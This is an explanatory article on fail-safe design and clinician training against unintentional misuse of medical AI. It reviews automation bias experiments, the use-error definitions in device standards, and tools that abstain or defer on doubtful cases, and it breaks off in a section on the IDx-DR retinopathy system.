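# Fail-safe design and clinician training against unintentional misuse of AI in medicine

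## Misuse, use error and fail-safe design: the basic terms

Unintentional misuse of medical AI occurs when a clinician relies on a tool in a case where the tool does not merit it, without intending to break a rule. For example, a radiologist misuses image-reading software when she signs off a scan because the software marked it clear, although a careful look would have shown a tumour. The two broad kinds of remedy are fail-safe design, which changes the tool or the routine around it so that a failure does as little harm as possible, and training, which changes what the clinician knows and practises. Much of the vocabulary is older than medical AI and comes from research on autopilots and ship navigation, and from safety standards for medical devices.

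The tools themselves differ a good deal:

- Image readers analyse X-rays, scans or photographs and mark suspected disease.
- Risk scores and alerts turn the data in a patient's record into an estimate of danger, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and may page a nurse or doctor when the estimate passes a threshold.
- LLM advisers answer clinical questions in prose; a large language model (LLM) is a model that generates text, such as those behind ChatGPT.
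- Drafting tools write visit notes from a recording of the consultation, or replies to patients' messages, for the clinician to correct and sign.
- Closed-loop devices adjust treatment themselves: in FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration describes them as controlling a bodily variable automatically, by delivering energy or a substance in response to sensor readings.

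For everything on that list except the closed-loop devices, the output normally goes through a person before it affects the patient. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls this clinician the "final filter" and notes that the arrangement assumes people review AI output well and consistently, which they do not always do. Nobody approves each dose from a closed-loop device, so the person's task is to notice when something has gone wrong.

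Older decision-support software followed rules written by experts. Most current tools learn from past cases instead, which makes their limits harder to see. Challen (2019) explained in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* that a learned system loses accuracy when a patient differs from those in its training data, and that a clinician who knows nothing about the training has little way to tell which patients these are.

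An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. A hospital installs an AI tool that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. (A lung collapses when air gets between it and the chest wall; a large collapse can kill.) A patient arrives with chest pain and a partly collapsed lung, but the tool does not flag the X-ray. The radiologist, who has a backlog of forty X-rays, glances at it and reports it as normal, and the patient goes home.

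### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual starting point is a division that Parasuraman and Riley drew in a 1997 review of how people work with automation of all kinds. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe misuse slightly differently, as inadvertently violating assumptions on which the automation's safe operation depends. The radiologist did this, because the hospital's arrangement was safe only if somebody read each film properly, and nobody did that afternoon.

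Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley traced it mostly to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that 10 films in 1,000 show a collapsed lung, and that an AI tool catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags are correct. A radiologist who finds that about five flags in six are false will soon give little attention to any of them, including the 9 correct ones. A similar problem appeared early in consumer devices. Challen cited preliminary results from a large Apple Watch study in which follow-up recordings confirmed only 34% of the alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The alerts were few, however, and he thought it too early to draw conclusions.

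Guarding against misuse can therefore increase disuse, and vice versa. A manufacturer can make the AI reader more sensitive so that it misses fewer collapsed lungs, but the extra false alarms give radiologists more reason to ignore it.

Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" to describe designers automating a function, and managers installing the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The term does not imply malice. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A hospital that recovers the cost of its X-ray reader by halving the time allowed for each film abuses automation in this sense, and makes misuse by its radiologists much more likely. Such abuse seems a fairer explanation of the forty-film backlog than carelessness.

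### Use error and foreseeable misuse

Medical device engineers classify the same acts differently. They begin with the intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting that the manufacturer specifies, and ask how an act departs from it. Their definitions come from two international standards, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62366-1 on usability engineering, which is the design of controls and displays that people can operate safely. Van Vroonhoven (2022) compares the definitions in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, a white paper for the British standards body BSI.

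Under IEC 62366-1, a use error is something the user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The user may never notice it. The term is "use error" rather than "user error" because the cause may be a mismatch between the person, the screen, the task and the surroundings, not a fault in the person. The standard counts use error as part of normal use because people normally make mistakes.

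FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) added two further conditions, that the result must not come solely from a device failure and that it must have caused harm or been capable of causing it. (The August 2026 edition keeps the aim of minimising use errors and the harm they cause.) The condition about device failure matters more for AI than it did for infusion pumps. An AI reader that catches nine collapsed lungs in ten will miss the tenth while working to specification, so it is hard to say that anything malfunctioned, and equally hard to attribute the whole result to the radiologist. The word "solely" allows for both causes, and the 2016 guidance also has a category for hazards that involve use and device failure together. Most of the harm from accepting wrong AI output probably falls into that category.

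Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a wider idea. In ISO 14971, it covers any use that the manufacturer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can produce. The user may be a professional or a layperson, and the misuse may be intentional or unintentional. The manufacturer has to document such misuse and treat it as a risk to control, and cannot dismiss it on the grounds that users should have read the manual. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act has nearly the same definition, but adds that the misuse may also result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This matters in a hospital where the X-ray reader's output feeds a second program that drafts the report.

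"Misuse" has two meanings. In the standards it means a departure from what the manufacturer intended, and in research on automation it means overreliance. The glance in the example is overreliance. If the manufacturer's instructions tell radiologists to read every film themselves, it is also a use error and misuse in the standards' sense. Without that requirement, the standards' meaning may not apply.

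Deliberate wrongdoing is called abnormal use. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the amended text of IEC 62366-1, gives reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples. To count as abnormal use, the act must also lie beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. For example, a radiologist may know the instruction to read each film but deliberately skip it to clear a backlog. If the manufacturer could reasonably have blocked this shortcut, such as by hiding the AI reader's result until she had entered her own, it is not abnormal use, and the manufacturer cannot dismiss it as such. Van Vroonhoven places most sabotage outside risk management but makes an exception for hacking, because manufacturers can reasonably foresee it.

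### Fail-safe, fail-operational and silent failure

A fail-safe system moves to the least harmful state when it fails or when conditions go outside its limits. Railway signals, for example, are built to turn red when something breaks, so the trains stop and passengers are delayed. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) proposed that diagnostic software should similarly withhold a prediction when confidence is low, when data are missing, or when the patient lies outside the range of the training cases. Their example of an unsafe system is one that predicts a low risk of disease while some of the relevant data are missing, and gives the clinician no indication of how far to trust the prediction.

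The refusal is hard to build because not every algorithm estimates its own confidence, and Challen and colleagues warned that learned systems can be poor at detecting that their circumstances have changed. The change may be as small as a different scanner. They cited a system for reading retinal scans, published in 2018, that worked well on images from one scanner but not on images from another until its developers added a step to correct for the difference. A clinician looking at the output would have had no reason to think about the scanner.

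Engineers call it a silent failure when a tool fails without giving the user any sign. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The X-ray reader is also prone to silent failure because it indicates a reassuring result by leaving the film unflagged. An unflagged film looks the same whether the reader analysed it and found nothing, could not open the file, or was given a type of image absent from its training. A separate mark for "not analysed" would reveal the last two cases, provided the software can detect them, but not an abnormality that the reader analysed and missed.

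Some systems cannot stop safely. An airliner cannot stop in mid-flight, so its critical systems must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, perhaps in a reduced form. Closed-loop medical devices raise the same problem. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, FDA uses the term "fallback mode" for the state such a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor might return to a fixed background dose, which is a modest form of fail-operational design. If the fallback only sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin, the patient depends on somebody hearing the alarm.

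Medicine has many cases like this, where a missing output is itself dangerous. The reference book *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* defines a device's essential performance as any clinical function, beyond basic safety, whose loss or degradation past the manufacturer's limits creates an unacceptable risk. Whether the X-ray reader has such a function depends on how the hospital uses it. If radiologists read every film in order of arrival, a withheld answer makes little difference to them. But if the hospital uses the flags to decide which films to read first, a withheld answer can leave a patient with a collapsed lung at the back of the queue, unless unanalysed films go to the front. Radiologists may also stop using a reader that withholds its answer on a third of films. The manufacturer therefore cannot determine the safe state from the software alone.

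### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and ranks the ways of reducing it. According to van Vroonhoven, the manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot arise. One of his examples is a single-use device that nobody can physically reuse. If an inherently safe design is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as covers, barriers and alarms. The manufacturer turns to information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and user training, only if the risk is still too high. After each round, the manufacturer must verify that the controls work, re-estimate the remaining risk, and check that the controls have not introduced new risks.

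The first option on this list is hard to achieve for an image reader, because no known design removes every miss. The manufacturer can still design the software to miss less. Challen and colleagues cited a 2017 comparison in which dermatologists erred on the side of caution with moles that might be malignant, while the software did not. They argued that developers should train models to account for the different consequences of a missed disease and a false alarm. The check for new risks is especially important here, because a more cautious model can raise more false flags, which affect radiologists' attention.

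Training comes last because of where it acts. Van Vroonhoven splits the probability of harm into two factors, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 the chance that it then leads to harm. In the example the hazardous situation is a patient who leaves with an unreported collapsed lung. With the figures used above, and supposing that radiologists accept half of the reader's misses,

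P1 = 0.01 (films with a collapsed lung) × 0.1 (share the reader misses) × 0.5 (share of misses accepted) = 0.0005,

or one film in 2,000. A better reader lowers the middle number on every film, whoever is on duty. Training can lower only the share of misses that radiologists accept, and it does so through the memory and attention of one tired person at a time. Outsourced Pharma (2018), a trade publication, recounts FDA's point that memory decays, so that what a user recalls at the moment of use may be inaccurate or incomplete. The pressure also comes at the wrong time: AHRQ notes that automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it, is a particular problem when clinicians are rushed or overloaded.

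The 0.5 is too uncertain to rely on heavily. In 2016 the FDA considered the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, because many such errors appear only when people try the device in simulation. It advised manufacturers to judge use errors by the severity of the possible harm instead. A missed collapsed lung can be fatal, so under that advice it calls for a design control even if the acceptance rate is a guess.

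The ranking is also written for manufacturers. A hospital that buys a finished AI reader cannot retrain the model or redesign the screen. It does control staffing, the order of work and what its clinicians learn, so training ranks somewhat higher among its options than it does in the standard.

Each kind of defence would act at a different point in the case of the missed collapsed lung. A tool that withholds doubtful answers would have returned the film as unanalysed if, for instance, the image was blurred. A confidence display might have shown the radiologist that the AI reader came close to flagging the film. A decide-first routine would have made her record her own finding before she saw any result. A checking tool would have compared the film with her report and flagged the word "normal", provided it did not miss the collapse too. Training would have taught her which collapses this reader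 tends to miss and given her practice at finding them. Monitoring would have come too late for this patient, but a hospital that compares its reports with later diagnoses can find the pattern of misses and withdraw the reader or change how staff use it.

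## How automation bias leads clinicians to follow wrong advice

The risk estimate for the missed collapsed lung rested on a guess that radiologists accept half of the misses an AI X-ray reader makes. Researchers have measured acceptance more directly by showing clinicians wrong output and counting how many end up with the wrong answer. In most of the groups they tested, the share ranged from about 10% to about 80%, and in one very small group of trainees every answer was wrong. The share depends on who is reading, what form the output takes and how much work checking it takes.

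Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy of a harmless lump that the software rated as suspicious. In an omission error, she misses something because the tool did not flag it, as the radiologist missed the collapsed lung. Unlike a wrong flag, a missing one gives her nothing to examine and reject.

### How reliance builds up

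Reliance usually begins with a run of correct output. If an X-ray reader is right on 95% of films, a radiologist who starts using it has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no error in her first twenty (0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36). If she checks all twenty and finds no error, she learns that checking made no difference. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) built this stage into an experiment by first showing radiologists ten mammograms on which the software's suggestion was always correct, and introducing errors only afterwards.

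Whether a clinician follows an AI tool's wrong advice depends on how much she trusts the tool compared with herself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites research from the 1990s in which people tended to go along with a machine once they trusted it more than their own judgment. A trainee probably reaches that point sooner than a consultant.

Checking also takes time. Reading a film properly takes about as long with the software as without it, so a radiologist who wants to save much time has to read some films less thoroughly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that a mark on an image is easy to verify because the clinician can inspect the marked spot, while verifying a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis,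 but it fits several of the results below.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists reading mammograms with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, so this shift in attention helps when the cancer is in an area that draws their attention, but it can hurt detection when the cancer is elsewhere.

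By the time a clinician decides, she may already trust an AI tool's output more than her own first impression. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised readings after seeing an AI tool's output. They changed ratings for mixed reasons, including that the output showed something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the tool more than their initial judgment.

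### Acting on wrong advice

Sánchez thinks Dratsch's experiment gives the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had supplied them, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

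Three later experiments used other tasks. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums. They did this first alone and then, straight afterwards, with invented AI scores that favoured the wrong diagnosis on three of the photographs. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast cases. Each report came with either a sound estimate of the cancer risk or one that differed from the sound estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge from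 children's records whether each child had autism. For half of the records, software highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers when the output was wrong. The comparison column differs between experiments. Hedman and colleagues compared answers on the same three photographs with and without the AI scores, while the other experiments compared answers when the output was wrong with answers when it was right.

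| Experiment | Group | Comparison | With wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| | Up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| | 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| | 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |
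| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, choice of management | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism | Trainees | 68.8% | 0% |
| | Trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% |

In every experiment, the least experienced group did worst when the AI's output was wrong. It is less clear whether experience protects clinicians from following wrong advice. The most experienced doctors in the eardrum study lost 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students, and still scored higher because they had started higher. The advanced residents in the breast-risk study did resist the wrong estimates. They noticed the problem, rating their confidence in those estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents. But the errors were glaring, and the residents read the findings in written reports instead of having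 to find them on an image. They might well miss a subtler error on a real mammogram.

The autism figures are weak evidence either way, because the percentages imply that clinicians made only about ten decisions with a wrong suggestion on the screen. The trainees' 0% is probably based on four answers.

Commission errors can harm patients by leading to too much intervention or too little. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 among the very experienced. In practice, such errors would mean needless recalls and biopsies. In the breast-risk study, the more dangerous errors involved estimates that were too low. Early-stage residents chose the right management for malignant cases 48% of the time when the estimate was wrong, compared with 92% when it was right.

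Hedman and colleagues also found that, on the three photographs with wrong scores, participants changed 174 of their 322 initially correct answers (54%) to wrong ones after seeing the scores. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency, since people who judge a difficult photograph twice do not always give the same answer. Participants' average confidence on these photographs was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after they saw the scores, so the wrong scores made them less accurate without lowering their confidence.

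When the answer is a number, a clinician can follow bad advice part of the way. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each patch. A common measure of influence in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

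A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 55% has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the AI, giving its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Averaging the two estimates is a reasonable way to use an independent second opinion, and the experts did better overall with the AI. But when the AI's estimate is bad, averaging makes a good first estimate worse.

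In one study, the rate of outright automation bias, in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first assessment, was about 7%. Earlier studies in other specialties had found 6% to 11%. The experts assessed half of the image patches under a time limit. The limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but the experts relied more heavily on the AI and their wrong answers ended up further from the truth. Results on time pressure from outside medicine are mixed, with some experiments finding that people in a hurry rely on automation less.

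Commission errors also occur in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. Knowing about AI does not make doctors immune. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong LLM advice misled doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

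### When an unflagged image looks like an all-clear

Omission errors are harder to study because the tool's output contains nothing to accept or reject. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied them by tracking the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme in Britain, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked any region to which it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

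The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. With AI, they therefore missed about 61% of these cancers, not far from the guess of a half in the collapsed-lung estimate. But they missed 29% without the tool, so about 32 percentage points can be attributed to it.

Where the readers looked explains only part of this. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%, while their sensitivity fell by nearly half. The average length of a fixation hardly changed. The readers probably often looked at the cancer but dismissed it because they took the absence of an AI mark as evidence that it was harmless.

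On 14 cancer-free cases that the tool had wrongly marked, however, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly left alone) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the tool, but only two did when they could see the marks. The low scores may have reassured them, or the marks may have prompted a second look. Dratsch found the opposite, but his readers saw a finished category, which they could check only by judging the whole image again, while these readers saw an outlined spot they could inspect.

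According to AuntMinnie, the researchers concluded that manufacturers should prioritize reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms. One way is to lower the score at which the tool marks a region, so that it would mark any cancer scored at, say, 8. But readings take longer with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds when the tool showed none and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Clinicians who see too many false marks may also stop looking at them.

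### An average gain can hide the harm

Most evaluations of medical AI report whether clinicians do better with the tool overall, and usually they do. An invented example shows how this can be true while the tool makes some patients worse off. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases. With an AI tool she is right in 95% of the cases where the tool is right, and in 40% of those where it is wrong. If the tool is right 95% of the time, her overall accuracy is

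0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9225,

or about 92%. Out of 1,000 patients she gets about 122 more right than before.

The tool is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 patients. The doctor would have diagnosed 40 of these correctly on her own, assuming they are no harder for her than the rest, but she gets only 20 right with the tool. Twenty more patients are therefore misdiagnosed because of the tool, and the average does not show these errors.

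If she gains G percentage points when the tool is right and loses L when it is wrong, the tool breaks even when its accuracy equals L / (G + L). Here G is 15 and L is 40, so the break-even accuracy is 40/55, or about 73%. Experiments suggest that the threshold is often lower. Participants in the eardrum study gained 16 points when the scores were right and lost 16 when they were wrong, so the threshold was 50%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 4.8, so a tool that was right only 26% of the time would have broken even. Almost any tool that a hospital would consider buying clears these thresholds, so an improvement in average accuracy is weak evidence that clinicians are catching the tool's errors.

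The formula gives every error equal weight, though clinicians consider some errors more serious than others. It also assumes that the tool's mistakes fall on cases of ordinary difficulty. In the eardrum study, participants were right only 41% of the time on the three photographs with wrong scores before they saw those scores, so their accuracy had less room to fall. It would fall further with a tool that fails on easy cases, for instance because of an unfamiliar scanner.

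Doctors may also rely more on a more accurate tool. Suppose the tool improves to 99% accuracy and the doctor, now checking less, correctly diagnoses only 20% of the patients it gets wrong. The tool is wrong about 10 patients in 1,000. She would have diagnosed eight of them correctly on her own but now gets only two right, so the tool harms six patients, down from twenty. The improvement is worth having, even though she catches a smaller share of the tool's errors.

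Results with working models look much like the average in this example. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which eight pathologists read 658 lung cases both with and without the model's help, with a four-week break between. With the model, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%. Any errors in the advice were the model's own, since the researchers planted none.

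The gain amounts to about 447 more correct answers among 5,264 matched pairs. This is the number of answers the model corrected minus the number it made wrong. A trial can report the two counts separately, and the second is a better measure of automation bias than the net gain. The pathologists also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.76 instead of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good when they agree on the right diagnosis, but people who share a tool can also agree on its mistakes, and then a second opinion offers less protection.

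### What experiments with planted errors can show

The output was wrong in 14% of the cases in the eardrum study, 30% of Dratsch's test cases, 47% of the eye-tracking set and half of the breast-risk cases. Studies include wrong output this often because readers would otherwise have to review too many cases to encounter enough errors. If 0.4% of women who attend screening have cancer and a tool misses one cancer in ten, it misses one cancer per 2,500 women. A reader would need to review about 35,000 mammograms to come across 14 missed cancers.

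An enriched experiment can show that wrong output changes clinicians' decisions, and it can compare groups of clinicians or kinds of output under the same conditions. Because it measures the error rate only when the tool is wrong, it cannot measure how many patients the effect harms in practice. To estimate that, a hospital also needs to know how often its own tool is wrong, and on which patients.

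Even the conditional rate may not carry over to practice, where it could be higher or lower. Participants know that no patient will suffer, so they may read less carefully than they would at work. But they also have more reason to distrust a tool that is wrong on every third case than one that is wrong once a month. In a report by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, points out that people miss more as the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. Two-thirds of the cases in the eye-tracking set were cancers, so real screening, where cancer is much rarer, could produce more omission errors than the experiment suggests, though nobody has shown this for readers using AI.

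Ordinary screening provides the best check on the experiments. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. If readers regularly overlooked cancers that the software had missed, and gained little from it in return, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds with AI. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance but gives no sign of overall harm. These overall rates would not reveal a smaller group of women whose cancers the readers would have caught without the software.

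Published evaluations rarely look for that group. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, about 86% of which reported positive results. Relatively few measured the effects on patients.

### The dispute over the name

Some of what researchers call automation bias may have little to do with automation. Wrong information misleads people whoever supplies it, and a junior doctor may well accept a senior colleague's confident but wrong diagnosis. If that is the whole explanation, the term is misleading, because the errors come from an ordinary weakness in how people take advice rather than from the machine or the doctor's attitude to machines.

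Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine to each diagnose eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI system and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

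Wrong advice lowered accuracy sharply in both groups of doctors, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI system made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI system had produced it, but they followed it just as much.

This supports the sceptics as far as commission errors go. The experiment did not test omission errors, because every doctor received explicit advice and nobody had to interpret a missing flag. Software and colleagues also differ in practical ways that a label cannot reproduce. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, while software often shows its answer first. A colleague can also explain or express doubt when questioned. One faulty tool can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it. These seem good enough reasons to keep the term "automation bias", provided that nobody takes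 it to mean that doctors are especially gullible about computers.

The result suggests that a remedy such as telling doctors to be more suspicious of AI may change what they say about it without changing their decisions. Researchers can easily miss this because, in Strong's review, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on participants' self-reports.

Doctors in Gaube's experiment differed widely in how they responded to wrong advice. Among the radiologists, about 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 28% rejected the advice both times. Among the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. Some of the doctors who were misled had high accuracy overall, and none of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors would be misled.

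## Tools that withhold an answer or hand the case over

Nobody can yet predict which doctors will follow wrong advice, so one defence is to show all doctors less of it. A tool can abstain, giving no answer when its confidence or the quality of its input is too low. It can also defer, passing the case to a person according to a rule set in advance. Abstaining and deferring usually go together, because a scan that the software does not read still needs a person to read it.

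### Three gates

A case may have to pass three checks before the clinician sees an answer. The first is on the input. For the tool that detects collapsed lungs, the software would confirm that the file is a chest X-ray, that both lungs are in the frame, that the image is sharp and, if the manufacturer tested the tool only on adults, that the patient is an adult. People write these rules in advance, so a hospital can read and challenge them. Aviation has a close equivalent. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by clinicians and aviation experts, points out that automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and that pilots may not use them outside those limits.

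The second gate checks for data unlike the training data, including differences that nobody thought to list. One common method uses the numbers that the model computes from an image before producing an answer. The software measures how far a new image's numbers lie from those of the training images, and rejects the image if the distance is too great. If the developer sets the limit to reject about 1% of ordinary films, the gate may also reject most films from an unfamiliar scanner. Distance is a crude guide, because a harmless black border can push a film over the limit, while a film with a small, unusual tumour may pass if it is typical in every other respect.

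The third gate is a confidence threshold. An image-reading model typically assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the tool abstains if the highest probability is too low. This can't replace the second gate, because a model that has to divide 100% between "collapsed" and "not collapsed" will do so even for an X-ray of a foot, and may well put 98% on one of them.

A tool is more useful if it reports which check stopped the case. A nurse can retake a blurred image, but retaking it won't help if the model wasn't trained on images from that type of scanner.

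### How many answers to give up

Two numbers describe a tool that abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose that a tool reads 1,000 cases and gets 80 of them wrong. The developer then makes it abstain on the 200 cases where it is least confident, which hold 48 of the errors:

coverage = 800 / 1,000 = 80%

selective risk = (80 − 48) / 800 = 32 / 800 = 4%

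The error rate has fallen from 8% to 4%. Withholding 200 cases at random would have removed only about 16 errors and left the rate at 8%, so the confidence score is clearly informative. But 152 of the 200 withheld answers were right, and clinicians now have to work out those cases themselves. The 32 remaining errors all have confidence above the threshold, so the score doesn't flag them as doubtful.

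Whether patients gain overall depends on how often clinicians get the withheld cases wrong. If they get 10% wrong, the total is 32 + 20 = 52 errors instead of 80. If they get 24% wrong, there is no gain. The withheld cases are probably harder than average for clinicians too, so their error rate on them is likely to be higher than usual.

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived in work on machines that read printed characters, gives a way to set the threshold. If p is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, answering has an expected cost of p times the cost of an error, while referring the case has a known cost. The tool should therefore abstain when

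p > cost of referral / cost of error

If an error is 20 times as harmful as a referral, the tool should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. But medical errors aren't all equally harmful. If a referral counts as 1 unit of harm, a false alarm as 5 and a missed collapsed lung as 100, the tool should withhold an all-clear when the chance of a collapse is above 1%, but withhold a flag only when the chance of a false alarm is above 20%. A single confidence threshold for both answers is simpler to build, but it will be wrong for at least one of them.

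The rule works only if p is accurate. If a model estimates the chance of a miss at 0.5% when it is really 3%, it will issue an all-clear that it should withhold under the rule.

### A guarantee from past cases

Conformal prediction checks a model against past cases instead of relying on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. The developer sets aside a calibration set, made up of cases with known answers that were not used in training. In the simplest version, each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly.

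Suppose that there are 99 calibration cases and the developer will tolerate a failure rate, written α, of 10%. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If this is 0.85, then for each new patient the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient for whom the model gives 70% to a heart attack, 20% to pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) and 10% to acid reflux would get a list of two. The tool could be set to answer when the list has one entry and defer otherwise. The guarantee is that

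P(the list contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

This holds if the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't require a good model, although a poor one produces longer lists.

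The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the list could contain the right diagnosis for 94% of 900 ordinary patients but only 54% of 100 patients with an unusual condition, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists with a single diagnosis. If 500 of 1,000 patients get such a list, all 100 permitted failures could fall among them, and the tool would be wrong in 20% of the cases it answered. A hospital should therefore also ask for the selective risk.

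Exchangeability is also easy to lose. It no longer holds when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to admit sicker patients than those in the calibration set, and the formula does not detect the change.

### The retinopathy system that refuses poor photographs

IDx-DR is a working device with an input gate. It reads photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It works autonomously, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the image. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. The manufacturer funded the trial.

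Some checks have to happen before anyone takes a photograph. The trial excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and the FDA authorised the device only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff have to apply these limits because a photograph doesn't show whether a patient has reported symptoms such as floaters.

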